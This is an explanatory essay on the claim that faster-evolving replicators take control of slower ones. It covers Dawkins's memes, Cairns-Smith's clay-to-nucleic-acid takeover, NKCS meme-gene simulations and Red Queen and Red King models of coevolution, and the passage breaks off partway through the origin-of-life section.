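# Do faster-evolving replicators come to control slower ones? The argument from the first chemistry to culture and machines

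## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

In evolutionary theory, a replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself, as long as the copies inherit its variations and those variations affect how many more copies are made. Genes are the standard example. Several authors have argued that an earlier chemistry may have preceded genes, that human culture may form a second system of replicators on top of them, and that machines may be forming another. On this account, these seemingly unconnected episodes follow one rule: each new replicator arose inside something its predecessor had made, evolved much faster, and came to control that predecessor.

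The general claim comes from the zoologist Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). DNA had been the only important replicator for more than three billion years, he wrote, but it would not necessarily remain so. Whenever conditions let a new kind of replicator copy itself, the new replicators "will tend to take over" and begin their own evolution, which need not serve the old one. His example was culture, in which tunes, catch-phrases, fashions and ways of making pots pass from brain to brain by imitation. He coined the word meme for a unit of culture that spreads this way. Dawkins argued that once genes had built brains that could imitate, memes would automatically take over, and that they were already evolving much faster than genes.

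The physicist Freeman Dyson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Darwinian Interlude* (MIT Technology Review, 2005). The interlude is the era of competition between species that do not interbreed. Before it, according to a hypothesis Dyson took from the microbiologist Carl Woese, cells of all kinds shared their genes freely. After it, people will move genes between species at will. Dyson wrote that the interlude ended about 10,000 years ago, when humans began to dominate and reorganize the biosphere. Since then, he wrote, cultural evolution, which runs a thousand times faster than biological evolution, has replaced it as "the driving force of change".

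These are different claims. Dawkins's is about replicators in general, with culture as one case. Dyson said that cultural evolution is not Darwinian, because ideas spread sideways between people instead of descending from parent to child, so his version does not need memes. Culture could also be the "driving force of change", meaning the cause of most change in the living world, without controlling any genes. A more recent version falls between the two. Waring and Wood argue in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* that culture increasingly bypasses genetic evolution and weakens the capacity of genes to adapt. They suggest that the human inheritance system may be partway through a transition from genes to culture.

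Others have extended the sequence at both ends. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that nucleic acids displaced an earlier hereditary material, perhaps clay crystals, in what he called a genetic takeover. *Temes*, by the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010), proposed a third replicator in technology.

### Replicators, hosts and selection

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in copying that depend on the variation. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, treats this as an algorithm that runs on any information, whatever material carries it. Something can multiply without meeting these requirements. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry (2000), in *The evolution of replicators*, gives the example of fire, which he borrows from his colleague John Maynard Smith. One fire can start a thousand, but the colour, shape and temperature of a flame depend on its surroundings,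 not on whether a match or a burner lit it. Because a fire passes on no variations, selection cannot make later fires any better at spreading.

Replicators need something to copy them. Dawkins (1986) points out in *The Blind Watchmaker* that DNA replicates inside the machinery of a cell and written words replicate in photocopiers, and that neither seems able to replicate alone. A replicator's host is the system whose resources or machinery it uses. A virus's host is a cell, built by the cell's own genes, and a meme's host is a brain, also built by genes. The takeover claim concerns cases like these, in which an older replicator built the newcomer's host.

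Dawkins warned repeatedly that language like "taking over" and "controlling", which suggests a plan, is shorthand for the fact that some variants leave more copies than others. He defined a replicator's power as all its effects, however indirect, on its own chances of being copied. His example is a hypothetical mutation that changes the wiring of a beaver's brain so that the beaver holds its head higher while swimming with a log. Less mud washes off, so the log sticks better in the dam, the lake grows, and more of the beaver's offspring survive to carry the mutation. One replicator controls another when it exerts this power through the other's resources, behaviour or survival.

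### From "adapts faster" to "controls"

Set out in steps, the argument looks like this.

1. Anything that leaves copies of itself, with inherited variations that affect how many copies follow, evolves by natural selection.
2. A new replicator can arise that uses the products of an older one (cells, bodies, brains) as its host.
3. The new replicator adapts faster than the older one.
4. Some variations that increase the copying of the new replicator reduce the copying of the older one.
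5. Where the two conflict in this way, the outcome favours whichever adapts faster. *(This is the disputed step.)*
6. So the new replicator comes to control the older one.

Premise 1 is close to a truism, and viruses are enough to establish premise 2. Dawkins illustrated premise 4 with priestly celibacy. He supposed, "for the sake of argument", that marriage takes up a priest's time and weakens his influence over his flock. A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but a doctrine of celibacy could spread because celibate priests would have more time to pass it on to boys who had not yet decided how to live. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how the same behaviour can help one replicator and harm another.

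Almost everything then depends on premise 5. The case for it is that each time the newcomer develops a better way of using the host, the older replicator loses out until it evolves a defence. If the newcomer produces its next improvement before that defence arrives, the older replicator never catches up.

The claim could fail in several ways. The newer replicator depends on its host, so a variant that ruins the host also ruins its own means of being copied. The older replicator built the machinery that the newer one uses, and may have built it so that only some variants can use it. The newer one would then adapt quickly, but only within limits set by the older one. Faster evolution also gives little advantage once both sides have reached an arrangement that neither can improve on. Dawkins added another exception at the end of the chapter in which he announced the takeover. He wrote that genes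 and memes have no foresight, but that people can imagine the long-term consequences of their actions and so can defy both.

In 1976, Dawkins's only condition for the takeover was that brains be capable of imitation. He observed that memes evolve fast but did not use this as a premise. Ten years later, retelling Cairns-Smith's theory, he wrote that the new molecules took over from the crystals because they were "so much more efficient". He connected speed with takeover only when he turned to culture, remarking that a rate of evolution many orders of magnitude higher makes one think of takeover all the more. Opportunity, efficiency and speed are different causes, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

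### What "faster" means

Authors who say that one replicator evolves faster than another may mean its copying speed, its mutation rate or its rate of adaptation. Copying speed is the number of copies a replicator leaves per unit of time. The mutation rate is the number of copying errors per unit copied, or per generation. The rate of adaptation is how fast selection improves the replicator's fit to its surroundings. Premise 3 requires this last meaning. Copying speed and mutation rate contribute to the rate of adaptation, but neither guarantees that it will be high.

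An experiment by the chemist Leslie Orgel and colleagues, which Dawkins describes in *The Blind Watchmaker*, shows the difference between copying speed and the rate of adaptation. They took a fast-copying strain of RNA (a close chemical relative of DNA), supplied it with the enzyme that copies it, and added ethidium bromide, a poison that interferes with the copying. Copying slowed, but after about nine transfers to fresh test tubes a resistant strain had evolved and copying was nearly back to its old speed. They doubled the dose, waited for the recovery, and doubled it again. After about 100 transfers they had a strain that could copy itself in ten times the concentration that had inhibited its ancestor. The rate of adaptation here is how quickly the copying speed recovered after the poison reduced it. A fast-copying strain that made no errors would have stayed at the reduced speed indefinitely.

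Errors supply the variation, but a higher error rate speeds adaptation only up to a point. The same errors that produce improvements also corrupt earlier ones, and if they come too often, selection cannot preserve any improvements. Szathmáry comes close to equating a high error rate with fast adaptation in culture. A student who learns Newton's second law does not copy the connections in the teacher's brain, but forms hypotheses and tests them until his or her performance resembles the teacher's. The underlying connections in the two brains are therefore unlikely to be identical. Szathmáry concludes that cultural heredity is bound to be inexact and that this is why culture evolves faster than biology. That explanation can hold only if errors are rare enough for selection to preserve improvements.

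The standard way to put a number on adaptation is the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict how far a trait will shift in one generation:

R = h² × S

S is the selection differential, the gap between the average of the individuals that reproduce and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that gap that reappears in the offspring. R is the response, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. If the individuals that reproduce exceed the average by 0.2 standard deviations and heritability is 0.5, the next generation's average moves by 0.1 standard deviations. Dividing by the generation time, T, turns this into a rate:

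rate of adaptation = h² × S / T

Suppose a bacterial population with a one-hour generation and a human population with a 25-year generation both respond to selection by 0.1 standard deviations per generation. The bacteria move 2.4 standard deviations in a day, while the humans need 24 generations, or 600 years, to move as far. There are about 219,000 hours in 25 years, so the bacteria adapt about 219,000 times faster, although selection is no stronger and inheritance no better. No plausible difference in h² or S would make up for a difference that large.

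The figure of 219,000 is the difference that generation time alone makes at the outset, and we shouldn't expect bacteria to sustain it for 25 years. The equation is reliable for only one or a few generations, because selection uses up the variation it works on. After that, the pace depends on how quickly mutation supplies more. Variation runs out particularly soon in bacteria that divide without sex, since a single successful clone can fill the population.

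The calculation is harder to begin for culture because T has no clear value. A joke can pass from a child to a parent to a stranger in one afternoon, while a liturgy may wait decades between one learner and the next. Authors therefore tend to use the pace of visible change instead. In *Biological and Cultural Evolution*, Dyson (2019) repeats his factor of a thousand, but more cautiously, saying that cultural evolution "can be" that much faster. He compares about 200,000 years of biological evolution since our species arose in Africa with about 200 years for culture to turn farmers into city-dwellers. The ratio is a thousand, but the two changes have no common unit, and it is not obvious that the move to cities improved any replicator's fit to its surroundings. Rapid change alone also does not establish premise 3. As Dyson's essay notes, genetic drift, the random change in how common each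 gene is, can transform a small population quickly with little help from selection.

### Degrees of control

The argument's conclusion, like its premise about speed, can be read in several ways. In the weakest reading of Dawkins's sentence, new replicators "take over" merely by starting to evolve independently, which is true almost by definition and leaves the old replicators as they were. In the interesting readings, which come in three strengths, something also happens to the old replicators.

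| Grade of control | What happens to the older replicator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The new replicator replaces it in its role | Nucleic acids take over heredity from clay crystals, if Cairns-Smith was right |
| Capture | The new replicator diverts its resources to the new replicator's own copying | A virus uses a cell's protein-making machinery to build more virus |
| Steering | The new replicator changes its behaviour or the selection acting on it | A doctrine of celibacy keeps priests from having children |

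Arguments in this area often use evidence for a weak grade of control to support a claim about a strong one. If cultural habits alter which genes succeed, that is steering. It does not show that culture is about to displace genes, which still build every brain that culture depends on. Waring and Wood's thesis covers both grades. The weakening of genetic adaptation that they describe is steering, while a completed transition from genetic to cultural inheritance would be much closer to displacement.

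### Four questions for each case

A case in which a faster-evolving replicator came to control a slower one does not by itself support the claim, since it may have gained control for some reason other than its speed. Four questions help to determine whether speed was the reason.

1. Was the winner adapting faster, and by how much?
2. What did it come to control?
3. Was speed the cause, or was it fidelity, range of variation, foresight or dependence?
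4. What did the slower side do in return?

The answer to the first question should be a rate of adaptation where anyone has measured one. A generation time or a mutation rate is a substitute, and often a poor one. The answer to the second question should be one of the three grades.

The third question is the hardest, because new replicators tend to differ from old ones in several respects at once. One is fidelity, the accuracy of copying, which determines whether improvements last. Another is range of variation, which can differ enormously between two replicators that copy equally fast. Szathmáry gives formulas for the number of possible types. A replicator made of 100 units of four kinds, like a short stretch of DNA, has 4¹⁰⁰ possible types, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, if it passes on the order of the units. If it passes on only their proportions, as a self-reproducing droplet of mixed fats might,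 it has at most 176,851. Szathmáry calls heredity unlimited when the possible types far outnumber the individuals that could ever exist. A replicator with unlimited heredity might win even if it were slower, because it can go on producing improvements long after one with limited heredity has exhausted its possible types.

Foresight matters most for culture. Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution* reports that Waring and Wood's reasons include not only speed but also people's ability to choose which ideas and technologies to adopt, and culture's ability to correct itself in the short term. Deliberate choice speeds up adaptation, but if choice explains culture's advantage, the rule would not apply to a fast replicator whose hosts choose nothing. Finally, dependence concerns which side can survive without the other. A newcomer has an advantage unrelated to its speed if it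 can live in many hosts, or if its present host can no longer survive without it.

The best evidence on causes would come from comparing cases with similar dependence and heredity but different speeds. If the claim is right, a bigger advantage in adaptation should go with a higher grade of control. Cases in which the faster replicator lost are especially valuable for this comparison, but they are also the most likely to be missing. A new replicator that failed early has usually left no trace, so any list of known takeovers will make newcomers look more successful than they were.

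The fourth question is needed because the older side also evolves, and it can respond to the newcomer without evolving as fast. It may block access to the machinery that the newcomer needs, or take over some of the newcomer's functions. It may also come to determine which of the newcomer's variants reproduce, as farmers do with crops and livestock. Under this last arrangement, called domestication, the slower party determines what the faster replicator adapts to, however quickly it adapts.

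## Models of two replicators that evolve at different speeds

Premise 5, that a conflict favours whichever replicator adapts faster, is hard to check against nature because new replicators tend to differ from old ones in more than speed. A model can avoid this problem by making the two sides identical and then speeding one up. Bull, Holland and Blackmore's *On Meme-Gene Coevolution* (2000) did this with a population of memes and a population of genes, and found that fast memes can stop genes from adapting at all. In models of cooperation, however, the slower side often has the advantage.

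### How the NKCS model works

Bull and colleagues adapted the NKCS model, which the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman had devised with a colleague to study species that evolve in response to one another. N, K, C and S are numbers that the modeller sets. A string of N sites, each 0 or 1, represents a whole population, on the simplifying assumption that all its members are identical. Each site's contribution to the population's fitness depends on its own state, the states of K other sites in the same string, and the states of C sites in the partner's string. S is the number of partners, here one. The computer chooses at random which sites affect which.

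It also picks the contributions at random. Each site has a table with a number between 0 and 1 for every combination of the states that affect it, which makes 2^(K+C+1) entries. Bull and colleagues illustrate this with strings of three sites, where K and C are both 1, so each site's table has eight entries. They print the table for one site. In the version below, the three digits give the states of the site itself, its neighbour in the same string and the partner's site, in that order.

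| States | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

Suppose the site and its neighbour are both 1 and the partner's site is 0. The site contributes 0.36, and would contribute 0.52 if it flipped to 0. But the population's fitness is the average contribution of all three sites, and the flip may also change another site's contribution. If the flip changes the three contributions from 0.36, 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.52, 0.60 and 0.30, the average falls from 0.487 to 0.473, so the population keeps its old state.

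In each generation, one randomly chosen site flips, and the population keeps the change only if it raises fitness given the partner's current state. Modellers call this hill-climbing because they picture the possible strings as a landscape in which height is fitness. A larger K makes the landscape more rugged, with more but mostly lower peaks, so a population is more likely to get stuck on a low one.

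C makes the model one of coevolution. If the partner's site in the example flips from 0 to 1, the contribution jumps from 0.36 to 0.58, although nothing in the first population has changed. If the combination were 100, the same flip would cut the contribution from 0.75 to 0.47. Every step one population takes therefore changes the other's landscape, and the change is greater when C is larger.

### What happens when one side speeds up

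Bull and colleagues gave memes and genes 64 sites each and ran the model for 5,000 gene generations. They did ten runs on each random landscape and averaged 100 runs for every setting. They added a parameter to the model, T (not the generation time of the breeder's equation), which is the number of meme generations per gene generation. Kauffman's original model has T = 1.

When C was about 2 or less, changing the memes' speed made no significant difference to the genes or the memes. With stronger coupling, the genes' fitness began to fall when the memes were still about thirty times slower than the genes, and it kept falling until the memes were about ten times faster. At that point the genes effectively stopped adapting. In the most strongly coupled runs, their fitness ended near 0.5, the fitness of a string chosen at random. The memes gained steadily from extra speed between about a tenth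 of the genes' rate and about thirty times the genes' rate, but gained nothing from it outside that range. Doubling the number of sites to 128 changed little.

This is because a fast population can climb most of the way up a peak before its partner's next step moves the peak. For a slow population, the landscape changes many times between its own steps, so an improvement is often worthless by the time the next one arrives. The extra trials that faster memes got before the run ended do not seem to explain their gains, because they got the same extra trials in the weakly coupled runs, where the trials made no significant difference.

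Apart from speed, the two sides are alike, so the two sets of thresholds describe the same curve from opposite ends. A side gets the full benefit of speed when it evolves about thirty times faster than its partner, and it loses that benefit as its lead shrinks. Memes therefore start to harm genes while still evolving thirty times more slowly, because the genes begin to lose the advantage they had over memes that barely evolved. Nothing special happens when the memes overtake the genes, which is a problem for the simplest form of the takeover claim, in which being faster is the condition for control.

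We can also learn little about control from the model. The memes do alter the selection acting on the genes, which is the minimum that steering requires, but they don't push the genes in any particular direction or gain anything in particular from the result. They also don't divert resources or replace anything, so their effect is better described as disruption. The memes don't depend on the genes as a real newcomer depends on its host. In the model, genes with a fitness of 0.5 persist indefinitely, and so do the memes.

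### Doubts about the random links

Another problem, which Guttenberg and Rosa (2021) point out in *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, is that the NKCS model draws all its interactions at random from the same distribution and then never changes them. Each added link between memes and genes therefore makes the two more dependent on each other and harder to improve. Real replicators may divide the work between them in ways that limit this dependence. For example, a gene might set the length of a limb while learning adjusts how the animal moves it, so that changes in one do not spoil the other.

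Guttenberg and Rosa built a model without prescribed fitness links. Their agents were small neural networks on a grid, which received messages from up to 24 neighbours, selected some of them and sent out new ones. An agent left more copies of itself if its neighbours selected its messages. Messages that copied themselves accurately emerged, and new ones kept replacing old ones. When the agents also had to control a simulated two-legged walker, the messages neither helped nor harmed their performance. This is weaker evidence against Bull and colleagues than it looks, because the part of each network that handled messages had only a narrow connection to the part that controlled the walker. The finding resembles the NKCS result for weak coupling more than it contradicts the result for strong coupling.

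Bull and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Best that is a more direct counterexample. Its agents could learn by imitation while their genes evolved. When Best gave culture and genes opposite goals, genetic evolution combined with individual learning prevailed over culture, so conflict alone does not guarantee that culture wins, even in a simulation.

The speed effect also depends on how long the strings are. Bull later ran the NKCS model for 20,000 generations with strings of 20 and 100 sites (*On Coevolution*). With 100 sites, the faster side again did better and the slower side worse whenever C was above 1. With 20 sites, speed had no notable effect at almost any setting. The most likely explanation is that short strings soon reach a state in which neither side can improve by changing one site, so speed no longer matters. If so, the takeover argument requires replicators complex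 enough to keep finding improvements, as well as a difference in speed.

### What the slower side can do

In their second experiment, Bull and colleagues let the genes block harmful changes in the memes, which is a form of domestication. Whenever a change would raise the memes' fitness but lower the genes', the program blocked it with a fixed probability. When it blocked nearly all such changes, the genes did about as well as in the weakly coupled runs, and the memes almost stopped evolving.

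A partial veto worked much less well against fast memes. Bull and colleagues compared memes evolving at 1, 19 and 39 times the genes' speed and concluded that the genes gained a lasting benefit only if they blocked more than about 70% of harmful changes. As a rough explanation, suppose harmful changes arrive in proportion to the memes' speed. At 39 times the genes' speed, a 50% veto then lets through as many harmful changes as unrestrained memes would produce at 19.5 times. Genes already stop adapting when memes are ten times faster, so this veto doesn't help them. A 90% veto lowers the equivalent speed to 3.9 times, at which the genes can still adapt.

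The experiment shows that an effective filter can cancel an advantage in speed, but not that genes could evolve such a filter. The experimenters set the probability by hand, and the veto carries no fitness penalty. The program also identifies harmful changes without error, whereas a real filter would have to rely on cues that memes could evolve to mimic. Bull and colleagues suggest that a bigger brain could do the filtering, and connect this with Blackmore's hypothesis of memetic driving, in which successful memes favoured genes for larger brains.

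Bull and colleagues thought that genes might also keep up with fast memes through learning, by building bodies that adjust within a lifetime. Bull tested a simple version in *On Coevolution*, in which a new individual tried some further random changes after its inherited one. This helped in some weakly coupled runs, but generally lowered fitness when the coupling was stronger. Both sides evolved at the same rate in these tests, so how learning would serve a slow side against a much faster partner is still unknown.

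A slow replicator might also bring the fast one inside and slow it down. Bull (2009), in *Artificial Symbiogenesis and Differing Reproduction Rates*, had in mind the bacteria that came to live inside larger cells. He inferred from the speed curves that, whenever C was above 1, a slow host would gain by taking in a fast partner if doing so slowed the partner down. He then simulated a second step, in which some of the partner's genes move into the host's genome. Moving half of them significantly raised the host's fitness and lowered the partner's, because the moved genes changed at the host's pace and selection discarded changes to them that harmed the host. Moving up to about 30% generally made no significant difference to either side, so selection would not oppose genes moving a few at a time.

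### Pure conflict: the Red Queen

In the NKCS model, a meme change may hurt the genes or help them. Evolutionary game theorists study clearer cases by specifying each side's payoff for every pair of behaviours. In the simplest game of conflict, each population has two types. If the types match, population 1 gets a payoff of 1 and population 2 gets 0; otherwise the payoffs are reversed. Population 1 is like a parasite that infects only hosts of the matching type. When the parasites match the hosts, selection favours hosts of the other type. Once these have spread, it favours parasites of the other type. The cycle then repeats, so neither side wins permanently, but the side that switches sooner spends less time losing.

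Biologists call this advantage the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. The name comes from a hypothesis by the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen. According to *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014), the hypothesis is that species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet their fitness stays the same on average. The hypothesis is about why all species must keep evolving, whereas the effect is about which side gains when one evolves faster.

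Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, worked out how much it gains. Suppose that the two populations are of equal size N, that selection has strength w in both, and that useful mutations are rare. If population 1 produces mutations m times as often, because its generations are shorter or its mutation rate is higher, then in the long run

time winning / time losing = (1 + gm) / (m + g), where g = (1 + w)^(N−1)

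With N = 50 and w = 0.05, g is about 10.9, and a population that evolves ten times faster wins about 84% of the time. Greater speed raises this to 92% at most, because in populations this small, chance sometimes returns the fast side to the losing state. Veller and colleagues also found that larger numbers and stronger selection, which also speed up evolution, help a population win. Premise 5 holds in this game, though the faster side doesn't always win and the slower side never disappears.

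### Shared gains: the Red King

Many replicators and hosts also need each other. In *The Red King effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that when two species benefit from a partnership, the slower-evolving one is likely to get the larger share of the gains. *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (University of Washington, 2002) gives the example of ants and the caterpillars of certain butterflies. The ants protect the caterpillars from parasites, and the caterpillars secrete a sugary food for the ants. Each side would do best by giving little and receiving much.

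In the model, each species has a generous type and a selfish type. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) restates the game in a form that makes the payoffs easy to derive. If at least one partner is generous, both receive 2. A generous partner loses 1 if the other is selfish, and each loses 0.5 if both are generous. If both are selfish, neither receives anything. In each cell below, the ants' payoff comes first.

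| | Generous caterpillar | Selfish caterpillar |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous ant** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| **Selfish ant** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The best strategy is to be selfish towards a generous partner and generous towards a selfish one. The only stable outcomes are therefore the two in which one species is entirely selfish and the other entirely generous, and evolution determines which species takes which role.

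Let x be the share of ants that are generous and y the share of caterpillars that are. A generous ant earns 1.5y + (1 − y) on average, and a selfish ant earns 2y. Generosity pays for ants as long as fewer than two-thirds of the caterpillars are generous, and the same holds the other way round. The standard equations for how such shares change are

dx/dt = a · x(1 − x)(1 − 1.5y)

dy/dt = c · y(1 − y)(1 − 1.5x)

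where a and c are the speeds at which ants and caterpillars evolve.

Suppose that 50% of the ants and 30% of the caterpillars are generous at first. Both shares are below two-thirds, so generosity spreads in both species. If the two species evolve at the same speed, it spreads faster among the ants, because they meet more selfish partners. By the time two-thirds of the ants are generous, only about 34% of the caterpillars are. From then on, selfish caterpillars do better than generous ones. Eventually all the ants are generous and all the caterpillars are selfish, so the ants get 1 per encounter and the caterpillars get 2.

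Suppose the ants evolve at one-eighth of the caterpillars' speed and nothing else changes. Generosity still benefits both species at first, but the caterpillars become generous faster. Two-thirds of them are generous when only about 57% of the ants are. From then on, selfishness benefits the ants, which slowly become selfish while the caterpillars become entirely generous. The ants end up receiving 2, double what they received when they evolved faster, and the caterpillars receive 1.

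Bergstrom and Lachmann called this the Red King effect, and in a chapter of the same year they compared it with bargaining. A negotiator who can't make concessions can hold out for a better deal, since the other side knows this. Slow evolution puts a species in the same position without any foresight. The slow species stays roughly as it is for so long that the fast one does best by adapting to it.

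The same responsiveness helps the fast species if both start out mostly generous. As the Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) explains, the fast species then becomes selfish first and leaves the slow one to provide. The slow species benefits overall only because more starting points lie in the mostly selfish region. If every starting point is equally likely, the equations favor each species from half of them when both evolve at the same speed. They favor the slow species from about 60% when it evolves at one-eighth of its partner's speed, and from two-thirds if its partner is infinitely fast, so the advantage is moderate. It may be larger in nature, because selfish populations grow best and so send out the most migrants, which makes encounters between selfish partners more common. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, population structure magnified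 the slow side's advantage.

The two-thirds is the share of generous members above which selfishness becomes the better strategy, and it depends on the game. Gokhale and Traulsen let twenty individuals interact at once instead of two. One generous member is then enough to benefit everyone, so selfishness is the better strategy once more than 6.3% are generous, and a very fast species would win from about 94% of starting points. Even having each member of the fast species interact with two members of the slow one lowers the relevant threshold in the slow species from 67% to 44%, which is enough to neutralise or reverse the effect. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* that rewards for cooperation and unequal payoffs can also switch which species has the advantage.

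The same mathematics can apply to groups of people. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models senior and junior researchers who have to agree on whose name comes first on a paper. If the senior researchers are expected to contribute more, they lose more when a collaboration fails. They therefore adapt faster and accept the more accommodating norm, while the juniors adapt more slowly and can end up with the convention they prefer.

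### Which kind of speed, and over how long

The speeds in Bergstrom and Lachmann's equations have no clear biological meaning, since a species can evolve faster for several reasons. Veller and colleagues modeled these reasons separately and included chance, which affects evolution in any finite population. They also varied k, the payoff to each side when both are generous, which is 1.5 in Bergstrom and Lachmann's game. When k is small, two generous partners get in each other's way, as when both do the same half of a job. The table shows which side gains from a difference in each component of speed.

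| Source of faster evolution | Conflict, short run | Conflict, long run | Cooperation, small k, short run | Cooperation, small k, long run | Cooperation, large k, short run | Cooperation, large k, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | Faster | Faster | Faster | Neither | Slower | Neither |
| More mutation | Neither | Faster | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Stronger selection | Faster | Faster | Faster | Slower | Slower | Faster |
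| Larger population | Faster | Faster | Faster | Slower | Slower | Faster |

In the long run, every kind of speed helps in conflict, but in cooperation the advantage can reverse with time. This is because, in a finite population, a harmful mutation occasionally spreads by chance and breaks up the existing arrangement, and the partners then settle into a new one. Over long periods, the advantage depends on which side's favoured arrangement breaks up more easily.

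When k is large, an arrangement usually ends when the selfish side drifts into generosity, which lowers its payoff only from 2 to 1.5. Weak selection makes this drift easier, so the slower side loses its favoured arrangement more often and the Red King effect reverses. When k is small, an arrangement usually ends when the generous side drifts into selfishness and loses its whole payoff of 1. A population under weak selection can escape a bad deal this way more easily than its partner can, so the slower side comes out ahead. These effects can be large. When Veller and colleagues raised the strength of selection on one side from 0.15 to 0.16, in populations of 100, the time spent in that side's favoured arrangement, relative to the time spent in the other's, rose by 35% with k at 1.5 and fell by 30% with k at 0.8.

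Generation time makes no difference in the long run in either version of the cooperative game, even though it is the main reason bacteria adapt so much faster than people. The population with shorter generations is more often the one that moves into a new arrangement, but it is also more often the one that drifts out, and the two effects cancel. The cancellation is exact when mutations are very rare and the two populations have the same size and strength of selection. Veller and colleagues estimate that reaching the long run takes roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations for cooperation in populations of 50. This time grows exponentially with population size when selection is strong, so large populations may never get there, in which case the short-run columns are the relevant ones.

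Experiments have not settled how often the Red King effect occurs. *Strengthen or Weaken*, a review of microbes that feed one another, describes cases in which cooperation favoured the more slowly evolving partner and others in which it sped up evolution. But most of the experiments it covers measured how cooperation alters the speed of evolution, not how that speed alters each partner's share. Bergstrom told the University of Washington that the importance of the effect was still unclear, and that he did not expect selection to favour slow evolution for its own sake.

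A partnership can also change from cooperation to conflict. *From friend to foe and back* (Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff, 2025) models a host that can evolve to discriminate against harmful partners by interacting with them less, and a partner that can evolve to give more or less in return. The pair can end in one of two stable states, either with a host that discriminates well and a helpful partner, or with a host that discriminates poorly and a partner that exploits it. The relative speed of their evolution influences which state they reach. If discriminating reduces the host's fitness too much, a stable partnership can collapse into exploitation. The host's ability to discriminate plays much the same role here as the genes' veto did in the NKCS model.

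For the cases that follow, the models therefore predict that a faster replicator will do better where its gains are its partner's losses, as long as the two are strongly coupled and both can still find improvements. If a slower replicator wins such a conflict, it should be because it has found a way to filter or slow the faster one. Where both sides lose by failing to agree, evolving faster can be a disadvantage, and the slower replicator may benefit more without any such defence.

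## The origin of life: how nucleic acids may have replaced earlier hereditary chemistry

All known organisms store their hereditary information in nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), which are chains of units called nucleotides. Cells make nucleotides with the help of enzymes, and they make enzymes by following instructions in nucleic acids, so something else must have supplied the first nucleotides. They may have come from the chemistry of the early Earth, or from an earlier form of life whose hereditary material was later replaced by nucleic acids. Such a replacement would be the oldest and most complete takeover of one replicator by another.

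### Reasons to suspect a predecessor

Cairns-Smith, in *Seven Clues to the Origin of Life*, argued that chance could not have produced the nucleotides. He compared making a batch of them without guidance to throwing 140 sixes in a row, which would take about 10¹⁰⁹ attempts. If a player could keep each six and move on to the next throw, getting all 140 would take about 140 × 6 throws, or a quarter of an hour at one throw per second. Natural selection keeps past successes in this way. Cairns-Smith concluded that organisms without nucleotides must have existed first and evolved the ability to make them.

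The figure of 140 depends on there being no easier route to a nucleotide, and chemists have since made that less certain. According to the Science Museum's *in the beginning*, the chemist John Sutherland showed how RNA's building blocks can form under conditions plausible for the early Earth. In 2008, Cairns-Smith's *Chemistry and the missing era of evolution* still called a natural supply of these building blocks "geochemically implausible".

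Cairns-Smith also argued from the layout of metabolism. At its centre are about a dozen small molecules that cells readily convert into one another. They are made of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, some with phosphate, but none contains nitrogen. Nucleotides, which do contain nitrogen, lie far from the centre, and making one of those in DNA takes about eighteen enzyme-driven steps. If metabolism grew outwards from simple molecules, nucleotides came late. Cairns-Smith acknowledged that it could also have grown inwards. Organisms that used up a natural supply of nucleotides would have gained by making them from simpler substances, and then by making those from simpler ones still. He doubted this because many of the intermediates are unstable and would not have been available in the surroundings.

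### From clay to nucleic acid, stage by stage

The first stage needs a hereditary material simple enough to form without life, and Cairns-Smith proposed clay crystals. According to *Softening the "crystal-scaffold" for life's emergence* (2011), he thought they could carry information in the order of their stacked layers, in defects, or in an irregular arrangement of ions. A crystal extends its pattern as it grows. When it breaks, each piece carries the pattern and keeps growing, so the crystal reproduces without any copying machinery.

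Selection also requires the pattern to affect how well the crystal spreads. Cairns-Smith imagined clay crystals growing from mineral-rich water in the pores of a sandstone. Crystals of one shape clog the pores, cut off their own supply and stop growing. Spindlier crystals let the water through, so they fill the rock, and fragments wash into other rocks. He offered this as a plausible story to show how little the first stage needs.

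In the second stage, the crystals begin to make organic molecules. Some iron salts dissolved in water can turn carbon dioxide into formic acid under ultraviolet light, and titanium dioxide containing a little iron can turn nitrogen into ammonia in sunlight. Ordinary minerals do this inefficiently. Cairns-Smith suggested that selection could improve the yield by arranging clay into tubes, membranes and fissures, so that substances passed through a fixed sequence of reactions, as in an automatic factory that makes a single product.

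That apparatus could evolve only if each added step helped the clay crystals responsible for it to produce more crystals. Selection cannot act on future benefits, so it could not have favoured clay for making molecules that would be good at heredity a million years later. Cairns-Smith thought that formic acid might have kept the water's acidity steady while clay formed, and that cruder organic mixtures might have served as glue or as a screen against ultraviolet light. Long chain molecules could have had more specialised uses. The first nucleic acids would have been another such product, useful to the clay organisms for something other than heredity.

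In the third stage, this product begins to carry heritable information. Suppose the organism already uses a chain molecule as a building material, and a matching chain happens to be able to assemble on it. If the order of the molecule's units affects how it folds, and the folding affects how well the organism grows, selection can act on that order. The organism then has two hereditary materials. Cairns-Smith's summary of the theory, reproduced on the web page *Genetic Takeover* from his book of the same name, includes this stage of "both inorganic and organic genes". An advocate's web essay, also called *Genetic Takeover*, points out that the new material can vary freely at first because the organism does not yet depend on it.

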